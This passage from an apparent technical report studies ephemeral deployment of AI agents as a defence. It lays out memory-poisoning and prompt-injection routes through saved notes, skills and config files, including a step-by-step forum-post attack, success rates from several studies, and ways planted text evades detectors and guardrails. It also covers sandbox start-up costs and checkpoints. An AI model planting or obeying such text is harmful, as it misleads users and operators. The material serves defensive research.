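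Physical access is a bigger weakness. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have favoured low overhead over resistance to physical attacks. An attacker who stole an attestation key with a physical attack such as TEE.fail could pose as an approved enclave, receive the decryption key and keep the weights permanently, even if the lease lasted only one minute.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the overhead at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Companies are starting to offer this kind of protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and software it accepts. Anthropic has published its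 own design.

### Which threat each proposal addresses

The proposals deal with different attackers, so one can't replace another. Only rotation could affect the planted log line, and only if the line fails on some of the models.

| Proposal | Attacker it addresses | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training against misuse | Someone who has the weights and wants to adapt them to a harmful task | Use the model for other tasks, or try again from the original file |
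| Replacing the model | Someone without the weights who tunes inputs to one model | Use inputs that work on several models, or wait for a vulnerable model to return |
| Leased keys | Someone who steals the encrypted file, or a host whose permission has ended | Keep any plaintext copy, or attack the hardware to get one |

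## What happens to an agent's context and memory?

The control plane deletes the shop's microVM at 2:17, but the agent's notes stay in persistent memory, where the next agent reads them. This persistence is the main objection to ephemeral deployment as a defence. An attacker who can write to something the next agent reads can still influence that agent after the first one is deleted. The attack can last as long as the note does, which may be months, even if the control plane rebuilds the agent every minute.

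### What one instance leaves for the next

Agents pass text to their successors in several ways besides saved notes.

| Channel | How planted text gets in | How the next instance receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The agent saves a note about something it read | The memory store returns notes that resemble the new task |
| Summaries of past sessions | A model condenses a conversation containing the text | The harness adds the summary to the new context |
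| Skills (saved procedures) | The agent turns a finished task into reusable steps | The agent follows the steps or runs a script stored with them |
| Configuration files | The agent edits its own standing instructions | The harness loads the file at startup |
| Code repositories and tickets | Anyone who may commit or comment adds it | The agent opens them during its task |
| Shared caches of web pages or tool results | The cache stores a page containing the text | The agent gets the stored copy, even if the site has since removed the text |

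A model server's KV cache normally doesn't belong on this list, because it only speeds up the processing of text that a request already contains.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, uses several of these channels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw loads its configuration files into the context on every turn and that the agent can edit them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's skills can include scripts that run directly on the host without the model inspecting them.

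Agents can also send text to each other. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw that labelled messages from other sessions as the user's own instructions. An attacker who had hijacked one agent could therefore give orders to any agent that the hijacked agent was allowed to message. OpenClaw now records where such messages come from and leaves them out when it builds memory.

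Deleting raw data doesn't close these channels if the agent keeps its conclusions. Azure SRE Agent discards raw query results when a conversation ends, according to Microsoft, but keeps "session insights", summaries of symptoms, causes and fixes. If a planted log line led the agent to a false cause, that cause could remain in an insight after the line was deleted.

### From a web page to a new agent

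Suppose the shop lets its agent read the public support forum for its backup software.

1. An attacker posts on the forum that the standard fix for a full disk is a newer version of the backup program, and links to a download site that the attacker runs.
2. At 2:12 the agent looks up why the backup job filled the disk. It reads the post and saves a note recommending the new version, with the link.
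3. At 2:17 the control plane deletes the microVM and revokes the credential. The attacker never had a program in the sandbox, so the deletion removes nothing of theirs.
4. Three weeks later another server's disk fills up. The control plane starts a new microVM from the approved image, checks its attestation and issues an identity.
5. The new agent searches persistent memory for notes about full disks, finds this one and recommends the download to the engineer on call.

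The new agent correctly passes every check in step 4, because its code and hardware are sound. Narrow credentials and network rules don't help either, because the agent stays within its permissions. It only gives bad advice, which now seems to come from the shop's own records. The forum's moderators may have deleted the post by then.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this path on OpenClaw with four models. In each trial, the agent came across the attacker's email, chat message, forum post or marketplace listing during an ordinary task. The researchers then started a new session with the agent's saved files but none of the earlier conversation, and gave it a harmless task. The attacker's plan worked in 372 of 480 trials (78%). In some of these trials the agent did what the user asked and also sent the attacker a hidden copy of an email, so the user would have had little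 reason to suspect anything.

### How often does memory poisoning work?

Early attacks needed more access. *AgentPoison* (2024) requires the attacker to be able to write to the agent's memory store. Many of these stores convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's. AgentPoison searches for a trigger phrase that gives any query containing it an embedding close to the poisoned records and far from everything else. The attack worked on three kinds of agent without training the model.

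*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents MINJA, an attack without that requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent through intermediate steps to a harmful conclusion. The attacker gradually shortens the questions until the agent saves a record that looks normal. The attack reaches other users only if they share the same memory as the attacker.

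By 2026 researchers were testing attackers who had neither kind of access and could only put text where an agent would read it.

- Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent emails and calendar invitations to office assistants. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, so the assistant would later send that colleague's mail to the attacker.
- Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They used one reusable template for many different goals.
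- Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared OpenClaw with another agent, HERMES, using the same model for both.
- Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one piece of planted text to one tool result, then followed it through a series of later tasks.

| Experiment | Target | How often the agent saved the planted text | What happened later |
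|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory designs, four smaller models | 98% | The text changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time |
| Pulipaka and colleagues (goals involving actions) | Six large models with a built-in memory tool | 6.5% to 97% | On related tasks, agents acted on 60% to 89% of the planted memories placed in their context |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of saved texts affected a later session |
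| Dash and colleagues | HERMES | 67% | 65% of saved texts affected a later session |
| Yang and colleagues (text tuned to each memory system) | Five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% to 100% | The attack worked at least once in 30% to 71% of task series |

The last column measures different things in different rows, so it can't be used to rank the agents. The rows do show that an attack has to pass several stages, and that an agent that resists one stage can still be vulnerable at another. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a memory meant to trigger an action, but it acted on 60% of those the researchers placed in its context. Over all the stages, these attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones, so an attacker needs to guess roughly what the user will ask for later.

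An attack's success also depends on how the agent loads its memory. HERMES puts its saved memory into the instructions for every new session. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues ran it, searched its memory only when the model chose to. Multiplying the saving rate by the later effect for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Ma and colleagues' much higher figure for OpenClaw comes from attacks on files that it loads automatically, though they also used different models and attacks. Searching memory only on demand seems safer, but the agent may miss a useful note.

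#### Tests on deployed products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public websites of three AI assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so a new attack would succeed less often. They also measured only whether the assistants saved the memory, not whether they later used it. Still, the result shows that the attack can work outside a simplified test system.

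#### Why detectors miss it

Prompt-injection detectors look for text that gives orders, but a planted memory can be worded as a fact. Dash and colleagues' example is a network guide stating that re-entering a password at a certain address is "standard procedure". When Torres and colleagues had ChatGPT check their messages for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of those worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. In Dash and colleagues' test of four detectors, the best one caught 84% of attacks with obvious warning signs and 43% of the rest.

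#### Does planted text fade?

The effect of planted text usually weakens as an agent does more work. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems in series of up to 60 sessions on mixed tasks. In four of them, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, which always keeps part of its memory in the context, the attack kept working on about 15% of tasks.

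Memory poisoning also affects fewer tasks when the memory already holds many harmless conversations. When the researchers loaded about 50 of these first, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. However, an attacker may need to succeed only once, and in Memora, the most vulnerable system in this test, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the series.

### Short contexts as a defence

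Planted text can also do more damage within a single run if the run is long. The model processes its whole context again at every step, so it could ignore an instruction at step 10 and follow it at step 11. Each extra step adds less risk than it would if the steps were independent, because a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore it again.

Microsoft limited context for a different reason in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot gave strange and hostile replies in long conversations. The company said that very long sessions could confuse the model. It capped conversations at five turns, then began raising the cap within days. Users who reached the cap had to start again with an empty context and lost any progress they had made in the conversation.

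Models have changed a lot since then, but long conversations can still cause problems. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that refused a harmful request at first became less safe when a user kept pressing the request. The study doesn't attribute the decline to length alone, since persistence and length grew together. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) likewise attributes the safety failures in its tests to longer dialogues combined with escalating attacks.

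The evidence about planted text is more direct. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted text hijacked an agent, depending on when the agent first read it. In tasks with four tool calls, the attack worked 61% of the time when the text came with the first result, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and never with the fourth. Wen and colleagues attribute this to early text having more chances to work. Some of the gap may have other causes, because different tasks expose the agent to planted text at different points, and a nearly finished task offers fewer actions to hijack.

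Long contexts can also defeat guardrails, the separate models that check text for harmful content. *LongGuard* (2026) hid unsafe material in growing amounts of harmless text and tested 15 guardrails. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of the unsafe material in texts of about 250 tokens, but only 0.1% at 32,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%. An operator using a guardrail like WildGuard would catch far more unsafe material by keeping contexts short or checking each document separately before adding it.

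Many agents automatically summarise their context when it fills up, a step called compaction. Unlike clearing the context, this can carry an attacker's text forward. Dash and colleagues exploited this by repeating a false claim in several places, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The claim ended up in OpenClaw's memory 45% of the time and in HERMES's 85% of the time. HERMES was easier to attack partly because it compacts after only 2,200 characters, so more frequent compaction can make an agent less safe.

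### Sub-agents that read and disappear

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues built, keeps untrusted text out of the main context altogether. A short-lived sub-agent, which they call a worker, reads the text and passes back only a small result:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back and the type of each one, such as a name (text) or a price (number).
2. The tool runs, and its raw output goes to a new worker. The worker has the list of fields and a record of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's conversation.
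3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs another tool, a further worker handles that tool's output.
4. If a worker wants to do something with outside effects, such as sending an email, a separate model called the validator compares the action with the user's request. The validator never reads the raw output, so text planted there can't influence it directly.
5. If the validator refuses, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.
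6. The main agent receives the completed fields, and AgentSys discards the worker's context.

Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Setup | Attack success | Task success without attacks | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% | 48.3% |
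| Checks without separate workers | 8.6% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Separate workers without checks | 2.2% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 52.9% |

Separate workers provide most of the protection, but on their own they make the agent less useful. The checks reverse this, mainly by letting a worker recover from contaminated text instead of failing. Two stricter designs, CaMeL and IsolateGPT, stopped every attack in the same test but completed only 30% and 6% of tasks, respectively. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues report that it also remained effective on five other models, including GPT-5.1.

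The main agent checks only that the restricted result is valid JSON, a common data format, so a text field can still contain a sentence written by the attacker. Wen and colleagues targeted this weakness with attacks that told the worker to add an extra field, and with a program that kept rewording the attack after each failure. Overall attack success rose to at most 2.1%, though it reached 6.9% on the banking tasks.

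The shop could close most of this gap by letting workers return only numbers and choices from a fixed list. A worker would read the log and return how full the disk is, plus one of 20 known causes. The planted line from 2:06 could not get through as text, but it could still make the worker return a false number or the wrong cause. The agent would have no way to report a fault that wasn't on the list. The shop would also need to build its saved notes from these restricted results, because a note that the worker wrote directly would carry the planted text into memory.

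### Keeping memory without keeping the infection

An operator could give every agent an empty memory, but then the shop's agent would investigate the same backup fault from scratch each time. Several safeguards are meant to keep useful notes while removing planted ones. Researchers have measured how well three of them stop attacks: instructions to the model, records of origin, and quarantine. The case for role-based write permissions, expiry dates and rebuilding rests mostly on reasoning.

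#### Instructions to the model

A simple defence is to tell the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such an instruction. For attack goals about the assistant's preferences and behaviour, the refined instruction cut the saving rate to about 6% on Kimi K2.6 and to 1% or less on the other five models. The models still saved memories normally when a user asked them to. But when the attackers adapted their text to the defence, the saving rate rose to 15% on GPT-5.5 and 65% on Kimi K2.6.

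#### Records of origin

A memory store can record where each note came from and treat notes from strangers with more suspicion. Torres and colleagues tested three versions of this kind of filter. In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and two formulas decide whether to save it:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

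The filter saves a note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. Risk depends on the note's type and origin. Type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Origin is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction from a stranger therefore has a risk of 0.8, and the filter rejects it. If the same stranger sends a "new email address" for a colleague, the risk is only 0.08, so the filter saves it if it seems useful. This weakness may help explain why the filter admitted at least 70% of the planted messages on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

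The strictest version also checks whether a note could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts existing notes, and uses a second model to check whether the message manipulated the first. It let through 15% of planted messages on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding another check when the agent retrieves a note brought the whole attack's success rate below 12% on those three models and to 20% on Llama. The defences reduced the accuracy of the agents' answers, usually by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the attackers knew about the filter.

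The harness should record the origin, because a model with several sources in its context can't reliably tell which one a statement came from, as Dash and colleagues note. The cautious rule is to label each note with the least trusted source the agent had read before writing it. At the shop, this would make almost every note untrusted, since strangers can write to the server log. The labels would still help the shop clean up. If an engineer learned that the forum post was false, the shop could delete every note from any session in which the agent had read it.

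#### Quarantine

Ma and colleagues found that text can gain authority just by being in memory. They added to OpenClaw's memory a harmless rule that each document should include a short risk review. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for a review.

The ZoneClaw system lets an agent remember a claim without acting on it. It divides memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside material and can write only to the untrusted zone. The processes that plan and carry out tasks can't read that zone. A fourth process, the Gatekeeper, moves a claim into the trusted zone only if the policy or existing trusted notes support it.

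ZoneClaw reduced the number of successful attacks from 372 to 6 in 480 trials, and the agent completed the user's task in 458 of them (95%). In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted three harmless facts in all 30 trials and never promoted the attacker's instruction. Without the Gatekeeper, everything the agent read went straight into the trusted zone, and attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials.

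Ma and colleagues also tried two attacks designed specifically for ZoneClaw. One planted fake evidence that someone had approved the instruction, and the other split the instruction into harmless-looking pieces. Each failed in all 15 of its trials, but 30 failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%. The Gatekeeper is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so attackers might find wording that gets past it. The prototype separates its processes by limiting their contexts and tools, not through the operating system, so an intruder who could run code in the sandbox might be able to edit the trusted files directly.

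Quarantine makes an agent slower to learn. If the backup company really published a new fix on its forum, nothing in the shop's trusted notes would support it, so the fix would probably stay in quarantine until an engineer approved it.

#### Write permission by role

In Azure SRE Agent, a user's role determines which memories the agent can read and write. Microsoft introduced this rule because many people share one agent, and someone with few permissions could otherwise teach it something that later influenced an administrator's session. Ordinary users can now chat with the agent but can't change its shared behaviour. Microsoft has not published figures on how many attacks this stops.

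The rule should work well against an attack like MINJA, where the attacker is a user. It does little against the forum post, because the agent reads the post during a legitimate task and has permission to save what it learns. Under the rule, an ordinary user who discovers something useful also has to ask an operator to add it.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a planted note can last, but it deletes genuine notes just as quickly. Suppose a disk fills up at random, once every 30 days on average. If notes expire after seven days, there is only a 21% chance that a note about full disks, whether planted or genuine, will still exist the next time a disk fills up.

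Planted text can also outlive its expiry date, because an agent that follows a planted note may save a new note about what it did, and the new note expires later. In Yang and colleagues' tests of tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one copy made after the original. Preventing this would require giving each new note the earliest expiry date among the notes the agent had read, but anything useful the agent learned would then expire sooner too. Frequent expiry could also help the next attack, because planted text has more influence when fewer harmless notes are stored alongside it.

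#### Rebuilding from trusted sources

The shop could instead treat memory like a microVM, deleting all the notes every month and writing new ones from material its engineers control, such as the repair manual and incident reports that an engineer has signed. This would remove planted notes that nobody had noticed, but also any true notes that were never added to an official document.

As with a poisoned base image, rebuilt memory can only be as clean as its source. If the on-call engineer follows the agent's advice, installs the attacker's version and closes the ticket with "fixed by upgrading the backup program", the signed incident report will contain the false fix. Every later rebuild will put it back into memory.

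## What does ephemerality cost in speed, money and reliability?

Rebuilding a component can remove an intruder, but someone has to wait for the replacement to start. A new sandbox usually takes between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds to start, whereas a server for a large model can take more than ten minutes.

### Starting a sandbox

Published start times for Firecracker microVMs range from 30 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds, largely because researchers time different things. Firecracker's designers originally reported a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025), a microVM was ready 94 milliseconds after a function call, or 30 milliseconds if the host had configured it beforehand. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) reports over 150 milliseconds for a fresh boot. *Goldilocks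 Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, measures the full time to get a container running, which was 2.4 seconds with Firecracker, 0.68 seconds with gVisor and 0.57 seconds with Docker.

The software inside the sandbox can affect startup time far more than the type of isolation does. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), starting a container whose image was not yet on the host took 17.4 seconds, 15 of them spent downloading and unpacking one layer of the image. Restoring a snapshot with a large package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

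It is hard to know what to put in the snapshot, because the agent needed new packages after its first step in 31% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore built 33 snapshots and gave each request the one expected to get it running soonest, which reduced the average start time in their main test to 0.77 seconds.

Several companies rent out sandboxes for agents. ComputeSDK's *Burst TTI Benchmark* starts 100 sandboxes at once and times how long each takes to run its first command. On 1 December 2026, the median was 0.56 seconds for Daytona, 0.64 for Modal, 1.11 for E2B and 2.40 for Google Cloud Run. LogRocket measured 2.4 seconds for Modal in a separate test, so the test set-up makes a big difference.

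The choice of sandbox affects speed less when an agent has a longer task to do. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared containers, Kubernetes containers, a hosted sandbox and cloud virtual machines. The slowest took up to 110 times as long as the fastest to get a trivial command running, but only 1.9 times as long when the work included copying a code repository, editing it and running tests. The hosted sandbox started fastest. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

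### Starting a model server

A new model server has more to do before it can answer a request:

1. The cloud provider finds a machine with free GPUs.
2. The server starts its programs and imports their software libraries.
3. It copies the model's weights to the GPUs.
4. It compiles the model's code into fast GPU routines.
5. It works out how much memory is left for the KV cache, then records sequences of GPU operations so that it can replay them quickly.

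Even then its prefix cache is empty, so the first requests can't reuse any earlier work.

Step 1 is the least predictable. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that training jobs typically wait about 100 seconds for machines, and several hours in extreme cases. In *ShuntServe* (2026), a replacement machine was ready in 42 seconds and took another 62 seconds to fetch its share of a model's weights from remote storage. *SageServe* (2025) assumes that deploying a model takes ten minutes in a region that already has its weights, and two hours in one that doesn't.

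Researchers used to concentrate on step 3. ServerlessLLM, a system from 2024, keeps model files on each server and loads them through a faster pipeline. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined ServerlessLLM with a recent version of vLLM in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* and found that loading the weights was only 5% to 11% of the delay. For a 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds, while compilation took 24.4.

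Loading the model may become the bottleneck again as the other steps get faster. *Tangram* (2025) found this in a prototype that combined several optimisations, where loading time grew in proportion to model size.

*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) and *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) add measurements for a wider range of model sizes. The rows below cover different steps on different hardware, so they can't show exactly how the delay grows with size.

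| Parameters | Start time | What the time covers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 20 seconds | Steps 2 to 5, with the model's files already in main memory | Kabakibo and colleagues |
| 7 billion | 74 seconds | Steps 2 to 5 and the first token of the reply | Kim and colleagues |
| 14 billion | 85 seconds | The same | Kim and colleagues |
| 30 billion | 112 to 154 seconds | Steps 4 and 5, with compiled code already saved | Liu, Wu and colleagues |
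| 70 billion | 111 seconds | Replacing one machine in a group that shares the model | *ShuntServe* |
| 235 billion | 650 seconds | Steps 4 and 5, with compiled code already saved | Liu, Wu and colleagues |

These figures date quickly. Kabakibo and colleagues found that start times varied more than fourfold between versions of vLLM.

The Foundry system saves the results of steps 4 and 5 once and restores them at each start, which cut the time from 650 seconds to 3.9. Loading the weights takes another one to two seconds with the fastest methods, according to its designers. At those speeds, using a fresh server for each of the shop agent's 40 model calls would add about four minutes to its task, instead of more than seven hours. Speed is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to destroying a model server after each request. The bigger obstacle is that the agent would need exclusive use of all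 eight GPUs that the 235-billion-parameter model ran on.

Replacing a server on a schedule doesn't have to delay anyone, because the operator can start the new one before retiring the old one. Both occupy GPUs while the new one starts, so the extra capacity needed is roughly the start time divided by the server's lifetime. With a start time of 650 seconds, that is 0.75% for daily replacement and 18% for hourly replacement.

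Sudden demand is harder to handle. In *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, Liu and Hu (2026) tested a controller that predicts demand and starts servers early. On a real cluster with a one-minute start delay, it cut the share of replies that took more than two seconds to begin from 63.5% to 3.7%. Starting servers early leaves some of them idle. In their simulations, a similar controller ran 9.5 servers on average, when eight would have been enough for an operator who knew the demand in advance.

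### What 10,000 tasks a day would cost

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and can give each sandbox a lifetime of one tool call, one task or one day. The following figures are assumptions, apart from the price and the start time:

- Each task lasts 17 minutes and makes 50 tool calls, which take two seconds each. The agent spends the rest of the time waiting for the model.
- A sandbox takes 1.11 seconds to start, E2B's median in ComputeSDK's test.
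- The company pays E2B's current rates of $0.0504 an hour per virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour per gibibyte of memory. The default sandbox has two processors and half a gibibyte, so it costs about $0.109 an hour. Billing includes the start time.
- Demand peaks at three times the average. Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20 times the average in public records of model use.

With 10,000 tasks a day at 17 minutes each, the company has an average of 118 tasks running at once. It needs 354 day-long sandboxes to cover a peak of three times that. If it instead uses one sandbox per tool call, with 50 calls per task and 3.11 seconds per call, it pays for 432 sandbox-hours a day.

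| One sandbox per | Lifetime | Starts per day | Added waiting per task | Hours paid for | Hours with no tool running | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 3 seconds | 500,000 | 56 seconds | 432 | 154 | $47 |
| Task | 17 minutes | 10,000 | 1 second | 2,836 | 2,559 | $309 |
| Day | 24 hours | 354 | Almost none | 8,496 | 8,218 | $925 |

The shortest sandbox lifetime is the cheapest, because the company doesn't pay for a sandbox while the model is generating a response. The added waiting makes each task about 5% longer, which may annoy someone watching but hardly matters for an overnight job.

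This result depends on fast starts. If every call had to download an image and took 17.4 seconds to start, each task would take almost twice as long and the daily bill would rise to $293. The table leaves out the cost of the model and of moving files between sandboxes.

Cost also depends on how the provider bills. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* explains that customers pay for the resources they reserve, whether or not they use them. AWS charges for active use in its AgentCore Browser service and says that agents typically spend 30% to 70% of their time waiting. Under active-use pricing, a per-task sandbox would cost much less than $309.

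E2B doesn't charge for paused sandboxes, so the company could also pause each one between calls. *DeltaBox* reports that a self-hosted version of E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore it. If each save ran while the model was generating its response, 50 restores would add 21 seconds to a task. That is faster than starting 50 new sandboxes, but any programs an intruder had left running would resume too.

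### Paying for sandboxes that wait

A warm pool removes most of the start delay. In *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, Royal and Hockin (2026) say that Google's pools can hand out 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. At that speed, one sandbox per tool call would add about ten seconds to a task instead of 56.

The pool has to refill as fast as the agents empty it. At its busiest, the company would need 17 sandboxes a second. Each takes 1.11 seconds to start, so about 19 would be starting at any moment, and a pool of 40 would leave some margin. At E2B's rates, those 40 would cost $105 a day, more than twice the $47 bill for the sandboxes that do the work. Google keeps suspended virtual machines as a cheaper reserve for refilling the pool.

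Kim and colleagues kept one prepared set of programs per GPU, ready to load any model, and used each set only once. Building a replacement from scratch took 13.9 seconds, so 28% of cold starts had no prepared set available. Copying a template process that had already imported the software reduced the time to 7.6 seconds, and every cold start then had a prepared set.

A single-use pool keeps the main security benefit because the control plane still deletes each sandbox after its task. But if the shop always keeps one sandbox ready, attackers have a target even between tasks, and the shop pays for 24 hours a day instead of 17 minutes.

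The shop can limit the damage by giving a waiting sandbox no credentials or network access until it receives a task, and by replacing any sandbox that has waited too long. These measures matter less when the pool is busy. At 500,000 tool calls a day, a sandbox in a pool of 40 would wait about seven seconds on average.

Other ways of saving time create new long-lived targets. Copies of a template process start with much the same memory layout, which weakens address space randomisation. A poisoned template is also as dangerous as a poisoned base image. Kim and colleagues also let one server compile a model and share the result with the whole cluster. The other servers check that the compiled model matches their hardware and software versions before using it. This check wouldn't detect malicious code from a compromised server, so an operator would also need to verify signatures.

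### When a task is interrupted

A strict time limit sometimes destroys a sandbox before its task is finished. Cloud providers also reclaim discounted machines at short notice. *ShuntServe* reports that Microsoft's Azure gives 30 seconds' warning, AWS two minutes and Alibaba Cloud five minutes. Its system took 111 seconds to replace a machine, so the service would be down for about 81 seconds on Azure and usually not at all on the other two.

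Checkpoints, which save the work at intervals, limit how much progress a task loses. Suppose a checkpoint takes c seconds, the agent saves one every t seconds, and interruptions come every m seconds on average. Each interruption loses about half an interval, so the share of time lost is:

c/t + t/(2m)

The total is smallest when the interval t = √(2cm). If c is E2B's 1.07 seconds and m is eight hours between interruptions, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is under 1%.

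Speed matters more for agents that try several approaches and return to an earlier state whenever one fails. In *DeltaBox*'s tests, existing methods of saving and restoring state took 39% to 51% of such an agent's time. Saving only what had changed reduced this to 1% to 2%.

Restoring a checkpoint can also restore the attack. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* says a snapshot can preserve data including conversation history and intermediate calculations. If the shop saved its agent every four minutes from 2:00, the 2:04 checkpoint would be clean, but those from 2:08 onwards would contain the log line the agent read at 2:06 and any program the attacker had started. The shop doesn't know about the attack, so it would naturally restore the latest checkpoint. Starting from a clean image and copying in only reviewed files is safer, but it loses everything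 else the agent had learned.

#### Doing the same thing twice

Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. Suppose another of the shop's agents asks a payment service to refund a customer $40. The service pays, but the control plane destroys the sandbox before the agent can record the reply. The replacement agent starts from an earlier checkpoint, finds no record of the refund and sends another $40.

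Recovery by replay makes this worse, because the new instance repeats every earlier action. In the *DeltaBox* tests, a method that copied files and replayed actions took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it for the replay. Replay only adds delay if the actions edited local files, but the agent would send any payments or emails again.

An agent that may be interrupted needs idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. "Delete backups more than 30 days old" is safe to repeat within the same day, but "Delete the oldest backup" removes another backup each time it runs.

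A payment can be made idempotent by giving the request a unique key:

1. Before sending the request, the harness records its exact contents and the key outside the sandbox.
2. The payment service stores the key with the result.
3. After an interruption, the replacement resends the recorded request with the same key.
4. The payment service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

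The replacement must resend the recorded request instead of running the model again to decide what to do next. A language model might produce a slightly different amount or wording the second time, and the harness would treat that as a new request with a new key. If an outside service doesn't support keys, the agent should check whether the action has already happened, and ask a person if it can't tell. These measures don't stop a hijacked agent from requesting a second refund under a new key, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds.

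### When nothing new can start

A long-running agent needs the control plane mainly when it starts, but a short-lived one needs it for every task. In Agyn, as Benkovich and Valkov describe it, a notification service reports a new message and an orchestrator decides which agent to start. The platform then fetches the agent's secrets, requests a network identity and has Kubernetes create the containers. If each of these five services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work together 99.5% of the time. No agent could then start for about 44 hours a year, compared with nine if starting one depended on a single service.

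In October 2025, a fault in the address records for DynamoDB, an Amazon cloud database service, made it unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. The system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's virtual machines depended on DynamoDB. By Amazon's account, new virtual machines kept failing to start for about eight hours after DynamoDB recovered, while those already running stayed healthy.

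An eight-hour failure would block about 3,300 of the company's 10,000 daily tasks if each needed a new sandbox. With day-long sandboxes, the company could keep using the ones it already had, as long as their credentials remained valid. A warm pool of 40 sandboxes would run out in under six minutes at one sandbox per task.

Operators can remove some of these dependencies in advance. If each host keeps a copy of the approved images and their digests, it can start a sandbox while the image registry is down. A second control plane in another region protects against a regional failure, as long as the two don't share a token issuer or database.

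The operator also has to decide what happens when a security check is unavailable. *Tracekit Box* doesn't run without the service that approves and signs an agent's actions, and it stops a sandbox if it can't save a required record. This prevents an attacker from avoiding the checks by crashing that service, but crashing it stops every agent. Letting existing instances run past their time limits would keep more work going, but an attacker inside one could then gain time by disrupting the control plane.

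If the control plane has to send a command to delete each sandbox, an outage also leaves old sandboxes running while the operator can't replace them. A timer on the host, outside the sandbox, can enforce the time limit without a message from the control plane.

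## Can an incident be investigated after the component is gone?

Deleting every sandbox on a timer also deletes most of the evidence of what happened inside it, usually before anyone looks. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure took 19 hours to respond to its break-in. In that time, the shop could create and destroy its seventeen-minute agent 67 times.

Deleting the shop's microVM at 2:17 removes:

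- the contents of its memory, which may include decrypted keys and malicious code that the intruder never saved to disk
- temporary files, such as a script or an archive of data packed for sending
- the list of running processes, what started each one and which addresses they were contacting
- the context, including the planted log line, unless the harness runs elsewhere and keeps a copy

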